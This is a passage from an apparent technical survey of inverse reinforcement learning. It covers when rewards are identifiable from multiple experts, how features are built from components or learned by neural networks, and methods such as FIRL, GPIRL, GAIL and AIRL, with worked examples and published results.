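The learner knows the right-hand side and can solve for the 2n values on the left. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is then unique up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into an equivalent test that a computer can run. The matrix [B₁ B₂] must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its 2n columns are independent. The rank is one short of 2n because the constant remains undetermined. For the two cells before and after the wiring swap, the rank is 3, as required, so observing the expert in both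 settings would determine the reward up to a constant.

The test is simpler when only the discount factor differs. Rolland and colleagues showed that two discount factors are enough if and only if the environment meets the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. A second discount factor would therefore not help in the corridor. In a 100-cell grid, they recovered a reward that depended on both state and action, up to a constant, by changing either the discount factor or the randomness of the movements.

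A known deadline can have the same effect as a second discount factor. On the last step, an expert with the place reward has no reason to prefer either button, because the robot's next position no longer matters, while an expert with the button reward still presses the right one 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such changes in behavior near the deadline determine a reward that stays constant over time. The learner has to estimate a separate policy for each step, which takes many runs.

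These methods assume that the experts share exactly the same reward and that the learner knows their discount factors. They can also be sensitive to errors in the estimated policies and transitions. If the two settings are nearly alike, the equations may have a unique solution that small errors change greatly. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for errors in the transitions. It uses the second-smallest singular value of [B₁ B₂], which measures how close the matrix is to losing another independent column. If the estimated transition matrices are within ε of the true ones, this value must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

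Some ambiguities remain however many experts the learner observes. Suppose the weather is part of the state and changes independently of everything else. An expert may enjoy sunshine, but no action brings more of it, so this part of the reward never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, and proved that a reward is not identifiable from any number of experts if the state includes one.

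One of Rolland and colleagues' examples is an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. With 400 states and two environments, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed. But once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner could recover the weights exactly.

The learner may not need the exact reward to act well in other environments. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward consistent with two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing another expert there would not rule out any more rewards. In a 400-state grid with exogenous wind, the learner could not identify the reward, but after observing four experts under different wind patterns, it could act optimally under any other pattern.

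### Choosing the experiments

A learner that can choose the environments may need only a few of them to determine the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state, and an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely. They distinguish differences of representation, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that further experiments could remove.

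The method first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. For each pair of states, the expert can stay in the current one or move to the other, and the choice shows which has the higher reward. One experiment can test many pairs at once. In every remaining state, the expert then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble offered by the experimenter, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the expert is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

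Each answer halves the possible range for the indifference point, and the experimenter can narrow the ranges for all states in parallel. The number of experiments therefore grows only with log(d/ε), where d here is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

Real experimenters cannot send an expert to arbitrary states, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which the experimenter can only place walls. In the first maze of one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This does not show whether a second square, y, is also rewarding. The agent's paths in other mazes show that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers it when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

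For such restricted settings, Amin and Singh propose choosing each maze so that even the least informative response would rule out as many rewards as possible. They prove that this strategy needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible one. In 10 × 10 mazes where the largest reward was 10, the best of their single-maze methods still had a maximum error above 5.

### Selecting one reward by assumption

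When no further observations are available, the learner can impose a rule that only one of the consistent rewards satisfies. Economists often set the reward of a particular action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. This adds n conditions, which is exactly the number of free values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the idea by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

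Σ_a μ(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

Here μ is any reference policy and g any known function. The learner first estimates the expert's policy, which is a classification problem. It then computes Q^μ, the value of each action when the reward is log π − g (with σ = 1) and the agent follows μ afterwards. The selected reward is

R(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q^μ(s,b) + g(s)

In the button example, setting the reward of the left button to zero selects the button reward. If the expert cares about the place, this choice is wrong, because pressing the left button in the right cell then has a reward of 1. Normalisation is harmless for comparing policies in the original environment, where all consistent rewards agree on the differences in value. According to the same 2025 paper, the choice matters once the transitions or the discount factor change. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement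 Learning* (2025) instead selects a least-squares reward from the consistent set. This makes clear what the learner is estimating, but gives no reason to think the expert has that reward.

Assuming that the reward is simple can be closer to what people know about a task. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies experts whose reward changes over time. Its first assumption is that the reward changes rarely. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and extends each period for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy. This provably finds an explanation with the fewest changes.

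The algorithm can need a lot of data. In a grid of 25 cells with 50 time steps and five changes of reward, it found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million demonstrations, but only about one when given 200,000. The equations use the logarithm of each action's probability at each step, so small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions can greatly affect the result.

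The second assumption of Shehab and colleagues, which deals directly with unknown features, is that the rewards at all time steps are different weighted sums of the same few features. If these rewards are the columns of a matrix, its rank is the number of features needed. The algorithm looks for low-rank rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Because rank is hard to minimise, it minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. It then extracts a set of features from the result.

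In the test, an agent's interest in two places, its home and a source of water, varied over time. The recovered features closely matched the true ones, but only after Shehab and colleagues used the true features to choose among equivalent sets related by an invertible matrix. They also tested the learned rewards in a grid with added walls, scoring each by the log-likelihood it gave to behaviour that was optimal for the true reward. The learned reward scored −1.252, almost the same as the true reward's −1.250. Maximum-entropy IRL had the true features but scored lower, at −1.324, because it assumed a fixed reward. The variation over time gave the learner evidence about the features that a fixed reward does not provide.

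### What different experts leave open

The remaining ambiguity also depends on how the expert chooses actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the three most common behavioural models. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes better actions exponentially more often, judging each action as if all later choices would be optimal. A maximum-entropy expert is the soft-optimal expert of the earlier sections, whose action values account for randomness in its later choices.

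Skalse and Abate let the reward R(s,a,s′) also depend on the next state, which allows a change they call S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching the first and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching the second doesn't change the action's average reward or the expert's behaviour.

| Expert | Reward changes that leave the policy the same | What the policy determines in the same environment |
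|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, using every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Only which policies are optimal |

Noisy experts reveal more about the reward than optimal experts do, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. An optimal expert never takes the second-best action, so the learner can't tell whether that action is almost as good as the best one or much worse. If several actions are equally good and an optimal expert uses only some of them, the learner may not even be able to tell which policies are optimal.

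The ambiguity left by the noisy experts is harmless as long as the environment stays the same and the expert follows the assumed model. Skalse and Abate proved that this no longer holds if the transition probabilities differ in even one state. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. For all three models and any policy the expert might show, some pairs of rewards that fit the policy have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment.

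A tiny change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can have a large effect. In the example of S′-redistribution, if the probabilities shift from 50% each to 51% and 49%, the added rewards no longer cancel, and the action gains 20 on average. The redistributed amounts can be arbitrarily large, so they can outweigh any other part of the reward. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping. If the learner inferred a reward with γ = 0.9 and uses it with γ = 0.91, a potential of 1,000 leaves an uncancelled term of 10.

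This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and most of the rewards that produce it are bizarre. Skalse and Abate describe how to adapt the analysis when the true reward probably belongs to a smaller set, such as simple or sparse rewards, and the learner searches within that set. A short, correct list of features is one way to define such a set.

Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues avoid S′-redistribution in their positive results by assuming that the reward is the same function of state and action alone in every environment. This assumption can fail for ordinary tasks. If the coffee robot is penalized for a spill itself, the average penalty for a movement depends on how likely the movement is to cause a spill. The same movement has a different average penalty on a more slippery desk, although the person's dislike of spills has not changed.

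## Building features from a supplied list of components

A short, correct list of features would remove much of the ambiguity in inferring a reward, but designers can often name only the components of those features. For example, they may know that a driver pays attention to speed, lanes and police cars, but not which combinations of these matter. From 2007 onwards, researchers developed methods that construct features from simple components like these.

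### Why a weighted sum is not enough

Suppose a driver chooses to go fast or slow on each stretch of road, and a fifth of the stretches have a police car nearby. The driver goes slow near the police and fast elsewhere, and the driver's speed doesn't affect which stretch comes next. The learner has two components, F and P. F is 1 when the car is going fast, and P is 1 when a police car is near.

Under a reward of w_F·F + w_P·P, going fast instead of slow changes the reward by w_F on every stretch. The driver goes fast on the open road, which requires w_F to be positive, but slows down near the police, which requires it to be negative, so no pair of weights can explain both. Adding the product FP, which is 1 only when the car is going fast near the police, makes this possible. For example, R = F − 3FP gives 1 for going fast on the open road, −2 for going fast near the police and 0 for going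 slowly.

If there are only two components, a designer can add their product as a feature. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Each yes-or-no component can be required, forbidden or ignored, so M components give 3^M combinations. A highway simulation with 31 components has about 600 trillion.

### Growing a tree of conditions

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing all the combinations by growing a decision tree. Their algorithm, FIRL, alternates between two steps:

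1. Find a reward for every state under which the demonstrated actions are optimal. Of all such rewards, choose the one closest to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to this reward. The tree repeatedly divides the states by asking about one component at a time, and predicts the average reward in each final group, or leaf. The conditions leading to a leaf form a conjunction, such as "fast and near police", which becomes a feature in the next round.

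In the driving example, suppose the learner starts with no features and must give each demonstrated choice a reward at least 1 higher than the alternative's. The rewards smallest in magnitude that satisfy this are 0.5 for each demonstrated choice and −0.5 for each alternative.

| Situation | Share of stretches | Reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, open road | 80% | 0.5 |
| Slow, open road | 80% | −0.5 |
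| Fast, near police | 20% | −0.5 |
| Slow, near police | 20% | 0.5 |

The learner then grows the tree. Dividing the states by P doesn't help at first, because the average reward is zero on both sides. Dividing them by F gives averages of 0.3 for fast and −0.3 for slow. With only this division, the best policy would be to always go fast, which contradicts the demonstrations near the police. Dividing both groups again by P produces four leaves, one for each row of the table. In the second round, a weighted sum of the four features defined by these leaves fits the demonstrations exactly, and the algorithm can stop.

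The tree contains the right combination, but the reward is still ambiguous. It gives 0.5 both for going slowly near the police and for going fast on the open road, whereas the reward above gave 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The demonstrations cannot correct this because the driver had no influence over where the police were, which makes nearness to the police what Rolland and colleagues call exogenous. On a road where the car could change lanes, a learner with this reward would have no incentive to get away from a police car and speed up.

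### Adding features by boosting

An earlier method built features by correcting the learner's mistakes one at a time. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues described it in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007). They started from maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for weights that make the demonstrated path cheaper than every other path by a margin. Their extension, MMPBoost, repeats the following loop:

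1. Fit the weights of the current features and plan the cheapest path, with a discount for leaving the demonstrated path.
2. Label the places on the planned path as too cheap and those on the demonstrated path as too expensive.
3. Train a classifier to tell these places apart from their components.
4. Apply the classifier to the whole map and add its output as a new feature.

In one test, people drew paths on an overhead photograph. The components were the grey level of each pixel and five blurred versions of the image. No weighted sum of these was very useful, so MMP planned almost straight lines. MMPBoost first added a feature that was largely a road detector, and the paths it planned on a new area matched human ones well. In another test, Ratliff and colleagues used 301 examples from an operator driving a large robot off-road. After a few rounds, the learned costs reproduced the operator's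 paths better than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests, although the learner started with the engineers' own feature maps.

Levine and colleagues later compared MMPBoost with FIRL on a simulated three-lane highway with many irrelevant components. One of their two experts drove fast except near police cars:

| Method | Wrong predictions of the expert's action | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
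|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.38 |
| MMPBoost, started from one relevant speed component | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.54 |
| MMPBoost | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.06 |
| MMP | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.05 |

FIRL and MMPBoost had similar error rates but drove very differently. With MMPBoost, the car soon slowed to the lowest speed and stayed there. Starting MMPBoost from a relevant speed component fixed this, but the car then often sped past the police. Levine and colleagues attribute the difference to MMPBoost's classifier, which compares only two paths, so many irrelevant components can appear to separate them. FIRL's first step instead covers every state.

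### Learning how relevant each component is

FIRL assumes the expert never makes a mistake. If the demonstrations contain one, the algorithm has to build extra features to make the mistake optimal. The same researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun, removed this assumption in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) by assuming a soft-optimal expert instead. They also dropped the explicit list of features.

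A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how closely the function's values at any two points are related. In their method, GPIRL, the function is the reward. For two states with components x and x′, the basic kernel is

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here β sets how much rewards vary overall, and λᵢ is the relevance of component i. If two states differ by 1 in a single component with λᵢ = 4, the correlation between their rewards is 0.14, so the rewards can be very different. With λᵢ = 0.01, the correlation is 0.995, so the rewards must be almost the same. In the driving example, high relevance for F and P would let each of the four situations have its own reward without constructing FP.

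The learner adjusts the relevances and the rewards u at a chosen set of states to maximise

log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(u, λ, β)

The first term measures how well the reward explains the expert's actions. The second favours simple rewards and includes a penalty on each λᵢ, which pushes the relevance of unhelpful components towards zero. The method interpolates the rewards of all other states from those of the chosen states. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of chosen states, so Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations and a random sample of others.

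GPIRL was tested in "objectworld", a 32 × 32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. The reward was positive within 3 cells of an object of one colour and 2 cells of an object of another, negative within 3 cells of the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The expert's actions were noisy. With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps each, the learned rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. With 32 demonstrations, this held for up to 12 colours, which gave 768 yes-or-no components. FIRL and maximum-entropy IRL did worse throughout.

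In the highway task, where the goal was again to avoid speeding near the police, GPIRL did modestly better than the older methods on the training roads and much better on new roads. The older methods had learned rewards that fit the training roads but relied on the wrong components.

Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for methods that model the reward as a weighted sum of features, and they expected maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are known. GPIRL can also settle on a poor solution, so they had to restart it from several random points when they used a more flexible kernel. Its output is a set of feature relevances and interpolated reward values, so a person can't see directly from it that the driver minds speeding near the police.

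### A prior over conjunctions

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) combines readable features with a tolerance for mistakes. Its features are conjunctions of components or their negations, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The number of conjunctions needed is not known in advance, so Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process as a prior. Under this prior, each component in turn joins an existing conjunction with a probability that rises with the number of components already in it, and may also start new conjunctions. The prior favours a small number of conjunctions, and a further term leaves most components unused.

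The learner explores possible reward functions by random sampling. It can add a component to a conjunction, remove a component, negate a component, propose a new conjunction or change a weight. It tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable under the assumption that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. It has to solve the planning problem again for each change to the reward.

In objectworld, Choi and Kim's method found 4 features, while FIRL found 21. A state belongs to exactly one leaf of FIRL's tree, but several of Choi and Kim's conjunctions can apply to it at once. If a reward is the sum of two independent parts, one needing 3 leaves and the other 4, a single tree needs at least 12.

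The four features also included an irrelevant component, a third colour that had no effect on the true reward. In the true reward, the penalty for being near the first colour but not the second was always 2. In the learned reward, which had a larger scale, the penalty was 18.8 if the third colour was less than 9 cells away and 11.0 otherwise. The method still performed as well as GPIRL with optimal demonstrations, and better when the expert followed a policy with 20% random exploration. On the highway, it performed slightly worse than GPIRL.

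Choi and Kim also applied their method to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments. The components described the type of road, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and turning angle. They trained on four-fifths of the trips and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested every trip:

| Method | Turns predicted correctly | Share of route distance predicted correctly |
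|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set from how often each component occurs | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, components only | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL, components only | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim's conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The conjunctions improved on Bayesian IRL by less than two percentage points. Six of the nine learned features were single components, such as "hard left turn", so a weighted sum of the components seems to have been nearly adequate for these drivers. The reward also penalised highways and high speed limits, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, 2.27 miles on average. It would probably predict long drives poorly.

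### Features from the expert's policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli proposed a way to do without hand-made reward components in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The learner first fits a policy with adjustable parameters θ to the demonstrations. If the expert is optimal among the policies of this form, a small change in θ cannot improve the expert's value, so the slope of the value is zero:

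Σ d(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a) = 0

The sum runs over the visited state-action pairs, d(s,a) is the discounted frequency of each pair, and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. The learner can estimate everything except Q, the value of each action. This leaves one linear equation per parameter, and standard linear algebra gives a set of functions φ that span all the solutions. Each of them becomes a reward feature after subtracting its average over the expert's actions:

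ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s,b)

The slope of the value is zero at the worst policy as well as at the best, so the learner computes second derivatives to tell them apart. It discards features for which the expert is at neither a maximum nor a minimum, reverses the sign of those for which the expert is at a minimum, and gives the most weight to features that penalise deviations from the expert most sharply.

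The designer contributes knowledge by choosing the form of the policy. If the policy had a free probability for every action in every state, and the expert sometimes took each action, the equations would force Q to be equal for all actions in a state, and the subtraction would turn every feature into zero. Metelli and colleagues restricted the policy in their simulated taxi test to depend on the locations of the taxi, passenger and destination, and on whether the passenger was on board.

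With 100 demonstrations in this test, a new agent learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. The same happened in a task where a car has to climb a hill, with 20 demonstrations from an expert who acted at random 10% of the time. Such a reward speeds up learning because it scores each action immediately, as the button reward did in the two-cell example. Like the button reward, it can also be wrong once the transitions change.

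### Choosing among polynomial terms

Another option is to generate the candidates automatically from the state variables. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses every variable, its square and the product of every pair. With d variables, this gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, and FP would be one of them. A learner that matches the expert's averages for all the candidates also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states.

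Baimukashev and colleagues choose among the candidates using the maximum-entropy model, in which the log-probability of a path rises in proportion to its reward. They estimate each demonstration's probability from how densely the expert's states cluster, then test how well each candidate's total over the demonstration predicts that probability. They use the best candidates as the features for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

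They tested this on three standard control problems, using 100 to 200 demonstrations each. The scores are average total rewards, where higher is better:

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

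Selection made a large difference only in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or chance correlations worsened the result when the learner used all the candidates. The true reward in CartPole is 1 for every step that the pole stays up, and no weighted sum of the candidates equals that. The learner instead found one that led to similar behaviour.

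The ranking can miss a feature that matters to the expert if that feature never varies across the demonstrations. A driver may care most about avoiding collisions, but if every demonstration has zero collisions, the collision count can't predict which demonstrations are typical. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) added runs from a partly trained agent and labelled them improbable. They did this to reduce overfitting, but it also gives the learner some examples of what the expert avoids.

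This second method includes third-order terms. In tests on simulated walking robots, it selected 10 to 20 features per robot. On the two-legged Walker2d, the resulting policy scored 3,108, compared with 4,242 for the expert and 1,856 for adversarial IRL, which used a reward network with 609 parameters. Because the reward was short and explicit, the researchers could also edit it, and they made another robot run faster or slower by changing one weight.

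### What later work kept

The highway and objectworld results are now mainly of historical interest. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) said that conjunctions cover only a limited set of non-linear rewards, and neural networks have since become the usual choice for complex inputs such as camera images. But explicit combinations remain useful where people need to read or edit a reward. For example, researchers have grown reward trees from people's choices between pairs of flight paths, and language models can write rewards as code. Researchers also still look for ways to select a few relevant features from many candidates, as in the polynomial methods.

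### Limits of the components

None of these constructions can add information that the components lack. Two states with identical components always receive the same reward, whatever combinations the learner builds. Suppose the components record nearby cars but not whether they belong to the police. Going fast is worth −2 near a police car and 1 near a taxi or on the open road, and going slowly is worth 0. With one true feature for each situation, the best the learner can do is to give the first two situations their average, −0.5. The teaching risk is then

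√(1.5² + 1.5²) / √(2² + 1² + 1²) = 0.87

and no further combination can reduce it. The components also need to exist wherever the learner uses the reward. Levine and colleagues promised transfer only to environments in which the components are well defined.

Adding more components to be safe creates so many candidate features that some will fit a few dozen demonstrations by chance. For example, a state with 17 variables has 170 polynomial terms up to the second order and 1,139 up to the third.

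Finally, components that vary together can replace one another. If every police car in the demonstrations drives in the right-hand lane, "fast and close behind a car in the right-hand lane" may fit the demonstrations as well as "fast and near police". A penalty on the number of features will select one of them regardless of which the driver cares about. Levine and colleagues could expose such errors by using the true reward to score the learned policies on new roads. With a human expert, no true reward is available for scoring, so the learner needs demonstrations in which the police also use other lanes.

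## Learning features with neural networks from raw observations

A neural network can learn to compute useful quantities, such as the distance to a laptop, directly from a camera image, whereas methods that combine components need a designer to specify those components. The network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps.

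In IRL, the network receives an observation of a state and outputs its reward:

R(s) = w·φ_θ(s)

Here φ_θ(s) is the second-to-last layer's output vector, and w contains the weights of the last layer. The outputs serve as features, but the learner fits the parameters θ that produce them at the same time as w.

### Training features and weights together

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner extended the maximum-entropy method to networks. The slope of the log-probability L with respect to the weights was the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. If every state has its own feature, each reward R(s) is itself a weight, so

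∂L/∂R(s) = μ_E(s) − μ_π(s)

where μ_E(s) and μ_π(s) are the expected numbers of visits to s by the expert and by the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Changing one parameter of the network changes the rewards of many states at once, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_E(s) − μ_π(s)) · ∂R(s)/∂θ

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a network, gives the last factor. The same formula applies to the final weights w, where ∂R(s)/∂w is φ_θ(s), so the sum is again a difference in feature expectations, this time of the learned features.

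Suppose the coffee robot's network initially assigns the same reward everywhere, so the robot takes each route half the time. The robot's discounted number of visits to the position above the laptop is 0.45, and the expert's is 0. The error signal for the camera image at that position is therefore −0.45, so the update lowers the network's output for that image. The signal does not indicate which part of the image matters.

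Wulfmeier and his co-authors tested the method in "binaryworld", a grid of red and blue cells. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3 × 3 block around the agent are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Choi and Kim's method would need a separate conjunction for each of the 512 colour patterns. GPIRL assumes that similar patterns have similar rewards, but here changing one cell can turn a positive reward into a negative one. With 128 demonstrations, a network with two hidden layers reproduced the reward accurately, even though 30% of the expert's actions were random. In objectworld, where GPIRL's assumption suits the reward better, the network needed more demonstrations to match GPIRL.

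In another test, the input showed only which object, if any, was in each cell. The network had to learn the spatial relationships using convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position. Its performance approached that of a network with ideal hand-designed features, but it again needed more demonstrations. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015), Jin, Damianou and colleagues tried to reduce this need for data by learning the features with a Gaussian process too. Their model tracks uncertainty about the features, which makes it less likely to fit noise.

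### Sampling instead of planning

For each update, deep maximum-entropy IRL has to solve the whole planning problem in a known environment. This is practical in a small grid but not for a robot arm handling fragile objects. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact solution with samples. Under the maximum-entropy model with certain outcomes, the probability of a path τ is exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is therefore

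L = (average R(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Z

Only Z requires planning. If the learner draws M paths from some known distribution q, it can estimate

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for sampling some paths more often than others. For example, suppose the coffee robot's direct route has a total reward of −1.26 and its detour has −0.82, and that it samples the direct route once (q = 0.1) and the detour nine times (q = 0.9). The direct run then has a weight of 2.84 and each detour run has 0.49. Together, the nine detour runs have 61% of the total weight, which matches the detour's soft-optimal probability found earlier.

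The estimate is poor if q rarely produces paths that score highly under the current reward. Finn and colleagues therefore alternate between policy and reward updates. In each round, they improve the robot's policy a little under the current reward, add the new runs to the sample, and update the network's reward.

"Guided Cost Learning" tested its method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task the robot placed a plate in a rack, and in the other it poured almonds into a cup. The baseline, relative-entropy IRL, also uses samples but does not adapt the sampling distribution q.

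| Task | Relative-entropy IRL | Policy trained together with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Pouring never succeeded with a simpler reward that had no hidden layers, so the network's flexibility was necessary. But the fall from 84.7% to 34% shows that a successful policy can be learned alongside a poor reward. Finn and colleagues concluded that their rewards for complex skills tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, though they could still use the policy and discard the reward.

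### Imitation with a classifier

If only the policy is needed, the learner can skip learning the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that maximum-entropy IRL with unrestricted rewards, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert. Exact matching is undesirable with a finite set of demonstrations, because most pairs never appear in the data and the learner would have to avoid them completely.

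Their method, GAIL, uses a more forgiving comparison. A network called the discriminator estimates D(s,a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner receives a reward of −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. The discriminator and the policy take turns improving. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which makes no difference.)

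For given policies, the best discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the discounted frequencies of the pair under the expert and the learner. Take the expert who presses the right button 71% of the time, and a learner who presses each button half the time. In a cell that both visit equally often, D is 0.59 for the right button and 0.37 for the left. The corresponding rewards are 0.88 and 0.46, so the learner starts pressing the right button more often. Once the learner copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns log 2, or 0.69. A new agent trained on this constant reward would learn nothing about the task. The discriminator was informative only about the difference between the learner and the expert, and that difference has disappeared.

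GAIL worked well as an imitation method when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid robot, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning, which predicts the expert's action in each state, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged "ant", two methods limited to weighted sums of fixed features did worse than choosing actions at random.

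### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would remain after imitation succeeded. Their method, AIRL, gives it the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy, which is known, and f is a trainable function. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's policy. So f = log π_E(a|s), which still differs between actions.

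In the two-cell example, f is −0.34 for the right button and −1.24 for the left. Apart from a constant, this is the button reward, which fails when someone swaps the wiring. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second function h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

For the two cells, one solution sets g to 0 in the left cell and 1 in the right, and h to 12.41 in the left cell and 13.41 in the right. Pressing the right button in the left cell then gives 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, as required. The learner discards h and keeps g, the place reward, which still works after the swap.

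Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the expert's value function up to a constant, under these assumptions:

- The expert's reward depends only on the current state.
- The learned term g also depends only on the current state.
- Each action has one certain outcome.
- Chains of one-step links connect all the states, as in Cao and colleagues' condition for state-only rewards.
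- The expert is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, and the learner uses the expert's discount factor.
- Training finds the ideal f for every state and action.

The proof is short. With certain outcomes, log π_E(a|s) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − R(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′))

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for all states that the agent can reach in one step from s. Because all states are linked, V − h is constant across every state, and so is g − R.

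AIRL's result depends largely on the assumption that the reward is state-only. If the expert in the two-cell example actually cared about the button, AIRL would still return the place reward.

The best-known transfer experiment used the simulated ant. AIRL learned a reward from an ant running forwards. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of its legs, and trained a new policy on the learned reward:

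| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, copied without retraining | −58.8 |
| Discriminator on whole paths, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, while the other two methods failed to move it forward. In 2017 this was strong evidence that a learned reward could transfer where a copied policy could not, though the ant scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. It was weaker evidence about learned features, because in these control experiments g was a linear function of the reward's inputs and only h was a multilayer network. The state-only restriction also reduced AIRL's score in ordinary imitation, from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on a simulated running "half-cheetah".

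### Recovering a reward without the loop

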